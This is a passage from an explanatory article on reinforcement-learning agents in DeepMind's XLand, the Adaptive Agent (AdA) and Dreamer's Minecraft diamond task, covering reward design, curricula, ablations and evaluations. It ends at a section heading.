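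To compare agents overall, the researchers first divided each agent's score in a game by the score that the best known mixture of agents could guarantee in that game. A result of 100% means that the agent did as well as that mixture. Average raw scores would have been misleading, because 50 points may be excellent in one game and poor in another. The researchers then ranked the games from the agent's worst result to its best and took its result at several percentiles.

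From the third generation on, the program compared agents by their scores at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles across games. One agent counted as better than another only if it did at least as well at every one of these percentiles, so it could not make up for widespread failures with high scores in other games. For example, an agent that scores 100% in 85 games out of 100 and 0 in the other 15 has a median of 100% but a 10th percentile of 0. An agent that scores 60% in every game has 60% at both points, so neither agent would replace the other.

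Each task rewarded the agent only for satisfying one goal in one world. The pressure to be good at many tasks came from how the researchers chose which agents to copy.

The researchers also trained five generations of agents. Each new generation started with fresh networks and, for its first 4 billion steps, learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous generation, a method called distillation. The older agents also served as opponents and partners. To check that starting again was worthwhile, the researchers kept training the fourth generation alongside the fifth, and the fifth was ahead after the same amount of training.

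### Rewarding the agent for undoing its own success

In the first two generations, the reward for any change in task reward, |rₜ − rₜ₋₁|, replaced the task reward itself. Stooke and colleagues call this method self reward-play. Over six steps, two ways of behaving compare like this:

| Behaviour | Task reward at each step | Total task reward | Total under self reward-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal and stay there | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 |
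| Reach the goal and undo it, repeatedly | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 3 | 5 |

The task reward favours the agent that reaches its goal and stays, while self reward-play strongly favours the one that keeps switching.

The totals leave out the agents' unusual discounting. Whenever the task reward flips between 0 and 1, the discount drops to zero, so training ignores everything after the next flip. Until then, the usual discount of 0.99 per step applies, so a flip ten steps away is worth about 0.90, and one a hundred steps away about 0.37. The agent learns to cause the next flip as soon as possible, but not to make later flips easier. If its goal is to hold a ball, for instance, it has no reason to avoid throwing the ball off a ledge, even though it will then have to fetch it.

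Self reward-play rewards an agent for undoing what it has achieved, which encourages it to move things. Under the ordinary reward, an agent in a rewarding state may lose its reward if it moves anything. It can't see the reward, so it can't tell directly whether it is in such a state. Training therefore tends to discourage it from touching things. Under self reward-play, the agent never gets a point for standing still. After each success, it also has a good chance of solving the next task, because it only has to reverse the change it just made.

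Self reward-play makes XLand a less clear test of the claim about self-chosen goals. A program chose every original goal, and self reward-play adds only the opposite of each one, but the agent's own behaviour determines the situation in which each new attempt starts. Stooke and colleagues compare the method to asymmetric self-play, in which an agent called Alice changes the environment and another called Bob has to undo or repeat what she did. In self reward-play, one agent takes both parts. Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues presented asymmetric self-play in 2018 as a form of intrinsic motivation, so self reward-play is related to curiosity, although it does not measure novelty.

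After self reward-play, the agents could earn some reward on most tasks but were not very good at them. At the end of the second generation, the best agent earned some reward on 91% of the test tasks, a measure the researchers call participation, but its result was only 23% at the 10th percentile and 79% at the median. This is to be expected, because an agent trained to leave rewarding states will not collect much reward in them. From the third generation on, the agents trained on the ordinary task reward and soon surpassed these results.

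The final agent, from the fifth generation, never received the self reward-play reward, but it inherited habits of exploration from earlier agents that had. It began by imitating an agent from the fourth generation, which had imitated one from the third, which had imitated one from the second. The imitation applied only on steps that did not follow a reward, so a new agent learned from its teacher how to look for reward, and from its own rewards what to do after finding it. Describing the final agent as trained only on task rewards would be misleading without mentioning this inheritance.

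### Which parts mattered?

Stooke and colleagues ran ablations, removing parts of their method to measure how much worse the agents did. One set used agents that learned from scratch, as the first generation did. With the full method, participation reached 84% after 16 billion steps. It dropped substantially as they removed the task filter, the special discount and self reward-play in turn. With all three removed, the agent learned no meaningful policy.

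This matters for the argument about drives because the XLand agents had a huge and varied set of tasks in all of these runs, and variety alone taught them nothing useful. They also needed help finding rewards. Which kind of help was essential is less clear, because the removals seem to have been cumulative. If so, no run kept the filter while dropping self reward-play, and that run would have shown whether a good curriculum on ordinary task rewards was enough.

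A second set of ablations used the set-up of the third generation, in which the agents trained on task reward after a period of imitation, and compared 10th-percentile results after 20 billion steps. Replacing population-based training with a simple trial of eight agents on different settings reduced the best agent's result by about 20%. Replacing the goal-attention module with a simpler network as well lowered it by about another 30%. Removing the task filter caused the largest drop, about 65%, so the choice of tasks still mattered after the agents had learned to explore.

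### How well did the final agent play?

The test set contained 1,678 combinations of a world and a game. The agent played each with seven sets of co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. Some co-players stood still or acted at random, and others were agents from earlier in the project. The tests were zero-shot, meaning the agent had not practiced the tasks beforehand.

| On the test tasks | Best agent after generation 2 | Final agent, generation 5 |
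|---|---|---|
| Participation | 91% | 95% |
| Result at the 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Median result | 79% | 112% |

Stooke and colleagues examined the only test tasks on which the final agent never scored and concluded that no human could have solved them either. Most required the agent to make an opponent hold something or stand on a certain floor, and the opponent would not cooperate. In one task, a rare physics bug had put the object out of reach.

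Scoring on a task is a low bar because one rewarded step out of 900 is enough, so the percentile results are more informative. At the 10th percentile, the agent got 82% of the reference score, which means it was competent across a broad range of tasks. Its median was 112%, so it usually did better than the mixture of older agents that set the reference score. This does not mean that it played better than a person or close to perfectly.

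The researchers also made 42 tasks by hand, many of them unlike anything the agent would normally meet in training. The final agent scored on 36 of them. Its average return was 585, which is at least 65% of the best possible, since no task can give more than 900. Some of the tasks were easy, including one where the agent only had to stay where it started.

In other tasks, the improvement between generations is easy to see. In capture the flag, the fourth-generation agent could take the opponent's cube but often got lost on the way home, while the fifth-generation agent usually got back. In another task, the agents had to keep a ball from rolling down a slope without holding it. The older agent repeatedly lifted and dropped the ball, collecting reward while it fell. The newer one threw the ball up the slope and blocked it with its body, sometimes trapping it against a wall for the rest of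 the episode.

Skills from other games carried over to hide and seek. The full game was held out of training, but the agents had trained on games in which they had to see another player who was busy with something else. When saved copies from different points in the fifth generation's training played each other, later copies were better at both hiding and seeking. Other matches between the copies suggested that the agent also came to avoid conflict more often.

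The researchers also trained the agent on some of the hand-made tasks, one at a time, for 100 million steps each. Each run took about 30 minutes of computing, equivalent to five months of play at normal speed. The agent's average return rose from 39% of the 900-point maximum without practice to 77% with it. A new agent given the same practice averaged 9% and got no reward on most of the tasks. These figures overstate the gap from perfect play, because even a perfect player needs time to reach its goal.

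The fine-tuning result is good evidence that varied training gave the agent reusable skills. The practised agent and the new one had the same amount of training on each task, but only the practised agent already knew how to move, find objects and read goals. But all the practice took place in XLand, so the comparison doesn't test transfer to a world with different physics or controls.

### Did the agent experiment?

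The most discussed examples come from two hand-made tests. In one, a purple pyramid stood on an upper floor with no ramp leading up to it. The world generator excluded such worlds, so the agent had never started in one during training. It moved around the raised block, then began throwing objects. After about five seconds, a slab landed with one end on the upper floor, and the agent used its gadget to freeze it there. A moment later, the agent's estimate of future reward rose sharply. The agent then climbed the slab and reached the pyramid.

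In the other test, the agent had three cubes in a large open room. The black and yellow cubes each had to be near the purple one but not near each other. The solution is to put them in a line with purple in the middle. The agent first pushed all three together. At about ten seconds it looked at them, with black and yellow still too close, and then moved them around again. It repeated this until about 50 seconds, when it happened on an arrangement that worked, looked at it, and stopped.

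DeepMind describes the agents' behaviour in unfamiliar games as generic trial-and-error experimentation. This is accurate if it means that an agent changes things until it recognises success. The published evidence does not show that the agent forms an idea about what might work, tests it, and uses the result to choose what to try next, although readers could easily take the description to mean that.

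The cube puzzle is too small to distinguish an agent that remembers its failures from one that chooses at random. If the agent only ever put the cubes in a line, the result would depend on which cube was in the middle, so there would be three possibilities. An agent that never repeated a failure would need two attempts on average, while one that chose at random each time would need three. Researchers would have to record many episodes, and preferably use a larger puzzle, to find out which kind of agent they had.

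Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may have thrown the objects to look for a ramp hidden underneath them or, more simply, that it may just stir things up when it doesn't know what to do. Self reward-play would encourage such a habit, and later generations could have picked it up by imitation. DeepMind likewise says that intention is hard to pinpoint in these agents and that their behaviour often looks accidental, although it occurs consistently.

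The evidence that the agent could recognise success is stronger. Since it could not see its reward, it had to judge from the images whether its goal was true. The researchers could tell from the network's internal activity, with a balanced accuracy of at least 80%, whether the agent was in a rewarding state. An agent that recognises success and habitually moves things around can solve many small puzzles without understanding them, provided that it can undo its mistakes and that solutions are common enough to find by chance. But the recognition was not always complete. In the cube test, the agent stopped at the correct arrangement, but its estimate of future reward remained low.

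### Where it failed

Those conditions did not hold in the hand-made tasks on which the agent never scored. In some of these tasks, the agent had to bridge a chasm with an object to reach its target. It fell in and could not get out, so it could no longer use trial and error to find a solution. Its training worlds had no inescapable pits, so it had never had a reason to be careful near an edge.

It also failed in worlds where it had to build several ramps to climb more than one floor. A lucky throw may produce one ramp, but several in a row are much less likely. Even a single ramp was not reliable. Stooke and colleagues report that the agent never scored on "Tool Use Climb 1", a task in which it has to use objects to reach a target on a higher floor. It is unclear how this fits with its success in the ramp test, or with the several clips DeepMind published of agents reaching the purple pyramid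 in different ways.

The agent also failed some tasks that involved another player. In one, the co-player followed the agent, and the agent was rewarded when the co-player stood on a certain floor. The agent only had to lead it there. But because the agent could not see the co-player's goal, it would first have had to notice that it was being followed, for example by moving around and watching the other player. It never did this, so whatever experimenting it did with cubes and slabs did not extend to other players. After 30 minutes of practice on an easy version of the task, however, it consistently led the co-player to the right floor.

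## How does the Adaptive Agent solve a new problem within minutes?

The XLand agents had one episode to solve each new game and could not see their reward, so it is hard to tell whether they learned from their failures. The Adaptive Agent, or AdA, gets several attempts at the same problem and sees its reward. Its weights stay fixed during a test, so if it reliably does better on the fifth attempt than on the first, it must have remembered something useful.

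### Worlds with hidden rules

AdA trains in XLand 2.0, which adds "production rules" to the original XLand. A production rule has a condition, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube, and a list of new objects. When the condition becomes true, the objects in it vanish and the new ones appear. A task can have several rules, and the program can hide a whole rule, one of its objects, or the relation that triggers it.

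In "Wrong Pair Disappears", a task the researchers made by hand, AdA has to hold a black cube, but the world contains none. One hidden rule creates the cube from other objects, and another destroys the objects the first rule needs. AdA can only tell the rules apart by trying them, and a wrong try makes the task impossible until the world resets.

A program builds each training task backwards. It picks a goal, then adds one to four rules that the agent must trigger to get the objects for that goal. It also adds up to ten useless objects and some dead-end rules, which use up objects and produce only useless ones, so an agent that combines everything it finds will often make the goal impossible. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* puts the number of possible tasks at 10⁴⁰ or more. The main single-player agent trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks, made by pairing 50,000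 worlds with 500,000 games.

### Several attempts, one memory

Each attempt, called a trial, lasts 10 to 40 seconds, or 75 to 300 steps. The world then returns to its starting state, except that AdA may face a different direction. In training, an episode consists of one to six trials of the same task with the same hidden rules. AdA keeps its memory between trials and loses it when the episode ends. Its inputs include the image, the goal, any visible rules, its last action, its last reward, and the number of trials left.

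This kind of training is called meta-reinforcement learning because the agent trains on many tasks to learn how to learn a new one. AdA's version goes back to *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and Chen, 2016), which proposed training a fast learning algorithm instead of designing one by hand. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly changes a network's weights over many tasks. The network's memory holds its observations and rewards so far in the current task, and the trained weights determine how it uses that record. The agent can then improve on a new task through memory alone, which is called in-context adaptation.

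### How task reward can teach exploration

Suppose a world contains three objects, and exactly one of the three possible pairs combines into something useful. The agent doesn't know which pair it is and has time to test only one per trial. A success is worth one point, and the right pair stays the same throughout the episode. The average totals for three strategies are:

| Strategy | 1 trial | 2 trials | 6 trials |
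|---|---|---|---|
| Guess once and repeat that guess | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Test new pairs until one works, then repeat it | 1/3 | 1 | 5 |
| Test all three pairs, then repeat the one that worked | 1/3 | 2/3 | 4 |

With six trials, the first strategy earns 6 points a third of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 2. The second finds the right pair on the first, second or third trial with equal probability, so it earns 6, 5 or 4 points, for an average of 5. With only one trial, remembering the result has no benefit.

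Ordinary reinforcement learning can discover the second strategy. Suppose the agent starts by choosing pairs at random in every trial. After a failure, an untested pair works half the time, while the failed pair never does. After a success, the same pair always works and the others never do. These differences affect the task reward, so training makes the agent more likely to switch after failing and to stay after succeeding. The agent has to remember what it tried and what happened, but it doesn't need a reward for novelty. An agent that tests every pair, even after finding the one that works, loses a point on average.

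In this example, each pair starts with a probability of 1/3 of being the right one, and after one failure the probabilities are 0, 1/2 and 1/2. An agent that is unsure which task it faces does best if it is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it updates such probabilities correctly and chooses the actions with the highest expected return, taking into account what each action might teach it. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) stresses that such an agent reduces uncertainty only when doing so raises its expected future return. Training over many tasks rewards this behaviour, because it raises the average return over tasks the agent can't identify in advance. A network that maximised this average would be Bayes-optimal for its training tasks.

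In practice, networks can come close to the best possible strategy on small problems. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained memory networks on ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks simple enough to have a known best strategy. In the gambling tasks, the network chose 20 times between two slot machines with unknown payouts and earned almost as much as the optimal player. The researchers could also translate between the network's internal state and the information the optimal player keeps, such as how often each machine has paid out.

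Some methods represent this uncertainty explicitly. *VariBAD* (2019) describes one that came close to Bayes-optimal exploration in a small grid world. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe AdA as a version of VariBAD with a larger memory, but the Adaptive Agents Team lists VariBAD among the alternatives to its own approach. AdA has no separate component that estimates which task it is in. If it tracks the possible tasks, it does so because this helped it earn reward in training.

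The three-object calculation explains how an agent can learn to explore a new task, but it assumes that the agent sometimes succeeds by chance during training. A random guess works one time in three here, but the chain of ten choices discussed earlier would take about a million random attempts. AdA avoids much of this difficulty because its training tasks have short chains of rules and a curriculum chooses among them.

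Exploring also sacrifices no expected reward in this example, since every first guess has the same chance of success. Learning to explore is harder when it means giving up reward. Suppose AdA could take a certain half point in every trial or try an unknown object that has a 1/3 chance of always giving a full point and otherwise gives nothing. With one trial, it should take the half point. With six, it should try the unknown object first, which earns about 3.7 points on average instead of 3.

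AdA does not seem to give up early reward in order to learn more when it has more trials left. If it did, its first-trial score should have been lower with eight trials than with one. The scores were almost identical, although AdA could see how many trials were left. The researchers say this behavior may be the best policy for XLand 2.0, but also note that AdA discounts later rewards, which may have made it short-sighted.

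### What the network learns from

AdA learns with Muesli, an algorithm that trains a small model to predict rewards, returns and the agent's own action probabilities up to four steps ahead. It uses these predictions to estimate which actions are better than average, then makes those actions more likely. *Muesli* (2021) reports that the algorithm matched the game-playing program MuZero's best results on Atari games without searching through long sequences of future moves. Unlike Dreamer's world model, Muesli's model doesn't have to predict what the agent will observe.

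Muesli also mixes some uniform randomness into the policy that each update starts from. This helps keep the agent from settling on one action too soon, so a little of AdA's exploration during training comes from the algorithm. The randomness isn't a reward, and it doesn't favour unfamiliar situations over familiar ones.

The agent's memory is a Transformer-XL, a network that stores records of earlier steps and, at each new step, gives more weight to the most relevant ones. In the standard set-up it can draw on about 1,800 steps, or six trials of the maximum length.

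The researchers compared this design with a recurrent network, which compresses the past into a fixed-size set of numbers that it updates at every step. With the same number of weights, the recurrent network failed to adapt. Letting it look up earlier steps recovered most of the difference, so direct access to past experience seems to matter more for AdA than the particular kind of Transformer.

### Choosing tasks by estimated regret

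As in the original XLand, most random tasks are too easy or too hard to be useful, so the researchers tried two ways of selecting tasks. The first modified the earlier filter to compare AdA with a policy that does nothing and to also require that AdA's scores vary.

The second method, prioritised level replay, keeps an archive of the 1,000 tasks with the highest estimated regret. Regret is the gap between the best possible return on a task and the return the agent gets. An impossible task has no regret, because even a perfect agent would score nothing. The program trains AdA on a task from the archive 20% of the time. Otherwise it samples a new task and measures AdA's performance without training on it. The new task replaces the archived task with the lowest estimated regret if its own estimate is higher. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021)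 gives a theoretical reason for training only on the archived tasks: learning from random ones can lead the agent away from the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.

Nobody can compute the true regret without knowing the best possible return, so AdA's curriculum uses the size of its prediction errors instead:

|rₜ + γvₜ₊₁ − vₜ|

Here rₜ is the reward at one step, and vₜ and vₜ₊₁ are the returns AdA predicts before and after that step. If AdA predicts a return of 50, then knocks a cube it needs off a ledge and predicts a return of 0, the error is 50.

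The program counts only prediction errors in the last trial, because earlier errors can occur even when the player could not have done better. In the three-object task, even a perfect player expects 1/3 of a point on the first trial and gets either 0 or 1. By the sixth trial, a perfect player knows the right pair and makes no prediction error, so a large error then is more likely to mean that AdA still has something to learn.

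The estimate can still be badly wrong. If AdA always fails a solvable task and correctly expects to fail, its prediction error is zero but its regret is large. Jiang and colleagues had warned that the size of value errors doesn't generally correspond to regret. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested two other common estimates in a robot navigation task and found that they correlated more with the agent's success rate than with its regret. As a result, agents spent much of their training on tasks they had already mastered.

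Rutherford and colleagues instead chose tasks with a high p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This value peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time and falls to 0.09 when it succeeds 90% of the time. Their method beat both prioritised level replay and random sampling on XLand-MiniGrid, a simplified open version of XLand. They did not test AdA's last-trial measure, which may work better than the estimates they criticised.

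AdA did much better with either method of choosing tasks than with random sampling, and prioritised level replay worked best, especially when the agent had many trials. The training tasks also became more complicated as AdA improved, although neither method selected tasks for complexity. A later section discusses whether choosing tasks by prediction error amounts to moving curiosity from the agent into the curriculum.

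### A smaller teacher, with no shaping rewards

For its first 4 billion steps, AdA also imitated a smaller agent that had already trained on the same kind of tasks, much as each new generation of XLand agents had imitated the one before. But AdA's teacher had learned from scratch, and the Adaptive Agents Team used no shaping rewards, which are extra rewards meant to guide an agent towards its goal, such as the bonus that the early XLand agents got for undoing their own success. The label "only task rewards" therefore fits AdA better than the XLand agents, if it refers only to rewards. AdA's training also relied on other signals, since it learned from its teacher and its training tasks were chosen using prediction errors.

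In the two-player set-up, the biggest network did worse than a much smaller one when both started from scratch, but clearly better when both had a teacher. Teaching also helped when the student and teacher were the same size, even with the teacher's experience counted in the comparison. The researchers suspect that a network learns bad internal representations early in training, and that a student with a teacher can avoid them.

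The main single-player agent trained for 100 billion steps, or about 420 years of play at normal speed. This took four weeks on 64 of Google's AI chips, after a week spent training the teacher. AdA was still improving when training ended.

### What happened on unfamiliar tasks

The researchers tested AdA on 1,000 tasks from the same generator, with worlds and games it had not trained on. They scored only the last trial, and divided AdA's reward by the highest reward that a copy of AdA got after extra training on the test tasks. A score of 1 means that AdA did as well as the copy, which may have been far from perfect.

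AdA improved with more trials on over 80% of the tasks. The largest gain came between one trial and two. AdA kept improving up to 13 trials, although it had never had more than six in training. On a single trial, it did as well as an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt had not made it worse at first attempts.

This is much better evidence of learning from experience than the XLand agents gave. An agent that moves things around until something works would do about as well on its eighth trial as on its first, because the world resets each time, so AdA's improvement must come from what it remembers. Four of the hand-made tasks, all named "Same Signature", are especially clear examples. They start in the same world with the same objects and number of hidden rules, so AdA can't tell them apart until it acts. One requires it to combine two objects of the same colour, and another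 requires it to trigger three rules.

In "Wrong Pair Disappears", AdA tries different combinations in its early trials and sometimes reaches the dead end. In later trials it collects the right objects and takes a shorter route. With eight trials, it does nearly as well as the practised copy. The researchers call this "structured hypothesis-driven exploration". The recordings are consistent with an agent that remembers which combinations worked, but they don't show what the network represents internally. Mikulik and colleagues could check this in their slot-machine tasks because they knew the optimal strategy, which nobody knows for XLand 2.0.

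AdA sometimes explores badly. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes a task in which AdA has to find a yellow cube on the right-hand path but tends to go left for several trials without reward. This is the losing strategy from the three-object example. When a person controlled the first trial and took the right-hand path, AdA reliably went right from the second trial on. It had never trained on demonstrations, so it seems to have used the person's successful trial much as it would have used its own.

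### The comparison with people

The claim that AdA adapts on a human timescale rests on 30 hand-made single-player tasks. The researchers recruited 100 people, who first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and how XLand works. Each person then played every test task once, with one, two, three, five or eight trials. Because people remember tasks they have already played, the researchers measured the effect of extra trials by comparing different people.

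Both AdA and the human players improved with more trials, and on most tasks AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the players', particularly over the first few trials. But the players reported lag, a delay between their actions and what they saw on the screen, which may have lowered their scores. The researchers therefore also divided each group's scores by that group's own maximum. This makes it easier to compare how quickly the two improved but removes any information about which played better, so the results support only the claim about speed.

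People also saw a much sharper picture than AdA and had unlimited time before each trial to read the goal and any visible rules, while AdA had hundreds of years of practice in similar worlds. "Human timescale" describes only how quickly AdA adapts after this training.

On some tasks, only people or only AdA succeeded. In "Spacer Tool", two objects have to end up close together, but they are destroyed if the player lifts or touches them. People could solve this by pushing them with a third object, but AdA couldn't, even after watching a person succeed or getting extra training on the task. The researchers say that such situations are extremely rare in XLand. AdA did better than people on a version of "Small Workstation" that showed all the rules but required players to handle eight objects delicately on top of a high plateau. No person solved it, probably because the controls made this so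 difficult.

### More memory, bigger networks, more tasks

The researchers also varied the size of the system. Most of these comparisons used one training run per setting, but five runs of one version gave similar results, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger differences.

Longer memories helped AdA, even when the standard memory could already hold the whole episode. Training on up to 24 trials instead of six, with a memory four times as long, allowed AdA to keep improving over episodes of more than half an hour. Lengthening the memory without training on longer episodes did not achieve this, because AdA had not learned to use the extra memory.

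Bigger networks helped most on the harder part of the test set and when AdA had many trials, but they also took more computing to run. When the researchers gave every network the same total amount of computing, a medium-sized one did best. Its Transformer had 57 million weights, compared with 265 million in the largest.

Agents trained on 25 billion tasks also did better on the test set than agents of the same size trained on 200 million, and the gap was wider for the larger network. The researchers think large networks are especially likely to overfit a small pool of tasks, which means learning habits that work only on the training tasks.

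Variety in the worlds may matter as much as the number of tasks. Agents trained on varied terrain kept improving as their networks grew, across the range tested, while those trained in one empty room eventually got worse, even though changing where the objects started kept the number of tasks similar. But the agents in the empty room had learned from a different teacher, one descended from agents trained in the original XLand, so the terrain may not explain the whole difference.

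These results support the idea that a large and varied set of tasks helps produce general competence. They don't show whether curiosity would help further, because the researchers did not train a version of AdA with a novelty reward.

### Two players

A second agent was trained on both single-player tasks and two-player tasks with a shared goal. Its partners were earlier copies of itself, starting with one that acted at random. On almost 90% of the two-player test tasks, it improved when given more trials.

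In "Pass Over the Wall Repeatedly", players separated by an opaque wall have to pass three objects over it in a particular order. With few trials, they explored, sometimes separately and sometimes together. Once they had found a solution, they divided the work and took shorter paths. They were rewarded only for reaching the shared goal, not for helping each other or staying together.

On 216 test tasks that one player could solve alone, two copies of AdA scored much higher than AdA with a partner that acted at random. The researchers took this as a sign that the copies were dividing the work. But a random partner can lower the score, for example by triggering a dead-end rule, so a partner that stood still would have been a fairer comparison. The recordings are therefore better evidence of cooperation than the scores.

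### What others have reproduced

DeepMind did not release XLand, so outside researchers have had to build their own versions. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) moves the main ideas into a 2D grid, where a computer can simulate millions of steps per second. It keeps the production rules, the dead ends and the repeated trials with memory that carries over between them. It leaves out the 3D images, and its basic agent uses a recurrent network without a Transformer or a curriculum.

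This agent's performance was far from optimal, especially on harder tasks. On the most varied set of tasks, it was still far from optimal after a trillion steps, ten times as many as AdA's. It also did much worse on types of goal that the researchers had kept out of training. These results don't contradict AdA's, because a plain recurrent network and random task sampling both worked poorly in AdA's own tests. The grid agent also had to discover its goal, which AdA can see. But the experiment shows that repeated trials and a huge amount of varied experience are not enough by themselves. The gap on new goal types is a reason for caution about AdA too, because its test tasks came from the same generator as its training tasks.

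Other work has tested parts of the recipe separately. Rutherford and colleagues confirmed on XLand-MiniGrid that the choice of tasks matters, though a different selection rule worked best for them. *METTA* (2026) provides evidence that long memory matters. Its agent learned long tasks with sparse rewards much faster than the alternatives, and its success rate was up to about 40% higher on unfamiliar families of tasks in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm problems. *ARM-FM* (2025) also uses XLand-MiniGrid tasks, but it has large pretrained models write more detailed rewards for the agent, so it doesn't test learning from sparse task rewards.

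*Vintix* (2025) points out that most experiments of this kind stay within one type of task. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) instead trains a language model over repeated episodes of games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack, then tests it on different games, including Mastermind and mazes. This applies AdA's form of training to games with quite different rules, but the language model, unlike AdA, starts with knowledge from human writing.

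## How did Dreamer find diamonds without watching anyone play?

The XLand agents practised on millions of tasks, and AdA had a pool of billions. Dreamer trains a new agent for each task, so its Minecraft agent practised on only one. The Minecraft test is therefore evidence about whether an agent needs curiosity to find a distant reward, but not about the effect of training on varied tasks.

### A model of the game

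*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), the Nature version of the Dreamer paper, describes three networks that learn at the same time. The world model predicts what will happen next, the critic estimates the return the agent can expect from its current situation, and the actor is the policy that chooses the agent's actions. The program stores the agent's experience as it plays and trains the networks on samples of it.

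Inside the world model, an encoder compresses each image into a short code. Another part keeps a running memory of earlier codes and actions and uses it to predict the next code before the next image arrives. Other parts predict the reward and whether the episode will continue, and a decoder reconstructs the image from the code and the memory.

A good code must contain enough detail for the decoder to redraw the image, but it must also be predictable. An encoder trained only for predictability could give every image the same useless code, so Hafner and colleagues put ten times as much weight on improving the predictions as on simplifying the codes. They also switch off both of these training goals when the mismatch between predicted and actual codes falls below about 1.44 bits, so that training can focus on the images and rewards.

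### Practising in imagination

The actor learns entirely from sequences that the world model generates. Each sequence starts from a real moment in the store. The actor chooses an action, the world model predicts the next code and reward, and this repeats for 16 steps. Generating these sequences takes little compute because the world model doesn't need to draw any images.

Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft* (2025) explains that Dreamer imagines future scenarios to guide its decisions. Each scenario covers 16 steps, or 0.8 seconds at Minecraft's 20 steps per second, so it is too short to include the whole journey to the diamond. Dreamer imagines these scenarios only during training. When the agent plays, the actor chooses each action without looking ahead.

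The critic connects these short sequences to more distant rewards. Suppose the agent is 16 steps from getting a log, which is worth one point. With Dreamer's discount of 0.997 per step, that situation is worth 0.997¹⁶, or about 0.95. Once the critic has learned this, an imagined sequence that ends there counts as leading to 0.95 points, even though it contains no reward. The critic can then learn that a situation another 16 steps back is worth about 0.91, and so on.

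### Why the agent keeps trying things

For each imagined step, training adjusts the actor to increase this quantity:

(R − v) / max(1, S) · log π(a) + η · H(π)

In the first part, R is the estimated return after the action, v is the return the critic predicted beforehand, and π(a) is the probability the policy gave the action. An action that turns out better than predicted becomes more likely. S, explained below, measures how widely returns vary.

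The second part rewards the policy for varying its actions. H is the entropy of the policy, −Σ π(a) log π(a), which is zero if the agent always takes the same action and about 3.2 if it chooses among 25 actions with equal probability. The scale η is 0.0003, so this part adds at most about 0.001 per step.

Such a small term matters only when the agent's options look almost equally good. If two actions differ by d in scaled return, the two parts balance when the agent prefers the better action by odds of e^(d/η) to 1. The odds are about 1.4 to 1 for a difference of 0.0001, so the agent keeps trying both actions, but about 22,000 to 1 for a difference of 0.003. The agent therefore acts quite randomly when no reward is in reach and mostly stops when one is. Some randomness always remains because Hafner and colleagues also mix 1% of uniformly random choice into the policy.

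The entropy term is a built-in push to explore that applies in every task, but it is much weaker than curiosity because it doesn't favor any particular states. It isn't part of the return R, so it gives the agent no reason to seek out places where it could act more randomly later, or to prefer an unfamiliar cave to a familiar one. A description of the agent as trained on "only task rewards" should still mention the term.

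### The same settings for every task

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually need adjusting for each new problem, partly because rewards differ so much in size. An Atari game may give thousands of points, while a maze may give only one. If the weight on the entropy term, η, were fixed, the term would have no effect in the Atari game and might dominate in the maze.

Dreamer divides returns by S, the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, but only when S is greater than 1. Suppose an agent has found no reward yet, and its estimated returns vary by 0.001 because of random errors. Dividing by 0.001 would make these errors look like large differences, and the agent would settle on an arbitrary action and stop exploring.

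The networks also predict compressed versions of large numbers, using the function symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1). This turns 1 into about 0.7, 1,000 into 6.9 and 1,000,000 into 13.8, so a single network can learn to predict any of them without enormous errors. The researchers removed these techniques one at a time and found that each mattered a lot on some tasks and little on others.

Some settings differed between sets of tasks. The researchers chose how often to reuse stored experience according to how much play each set allowed. In the preprint, they used a much smaller network for simulated robots than for games. But they did not tune Dreamer for Minecraft, where a training run takes too long for much experimenting. Danijar Hafner told Scientific American that the diamond test was an afterthought and the team had built the algorithm without it in mind.

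### Twelve steps to a diamond

In Minecraft, players gather materials from a world of blocks and use them to craft tools. Diamonds lie deep underground, and a player needs an iron pickaxe to mine one. Each episode starts in a new, randomly generated world and ends when the agent dies or after 36,000 steps (30 minutes). In each episode, the agent gets one point the first time it obtains each of 12 items.

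The first item is a log, which the agent can turn into planks and then sticks. From these it can make a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe. The wooden pickaxe lets it mine cobblestone for a stone pickaxe, which lets it mine iron ore. It can then build a furnace from more cobblestone, smelt the ore into iron ingots, and use them to make an iron pickaxe, which can mine the last item, the diamond.

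The agent also loses 0.01 points for each heart of health it loses and gains 0.01 for each one it recovers. This has the same form as Keramati and Gutkin's reward for reducing a bodily need, with missing hearts as the only variable. Recovering a heart cancels the penalty for losing it, so an agent with ten hearts can have a net loss of at most 0.1 points over an episode. That is much less than the reward for a milestone but much more than the entropy term, so it could well determine what the agent does when no milestone is near. Hafner and colleagues did not investigate whether the health reward helped.

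Hafner and colleagues also made the game easier to control. A player normally breaks a block by holding down a mouse button, but an untrained agent chooses again at every step and almost never repeats one action for long. The team put its chance of breaking a wooden block at about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰, assuming that it takes 400 steps. This seems too pessimistic, since researchers at OpenAI give 60 steps for a log, which would make the chance about 10⁻⁸⁴. Either chance is too small for an agent to learn by trial and error, so the team made blocks break within a few steps.

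The agent has 25 actions, some of which craft an item in one step, whereas a human player has to open a menu and drag materials into the right slots. The agent sees a small image of 64 × 64 pixels. It also receives its health, hunger and breath levels, exact counts of everything it carries, and the largest number of each item it has held so far in the episode. These maximums show which milestones it has already reached.

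### How often did it succeed?

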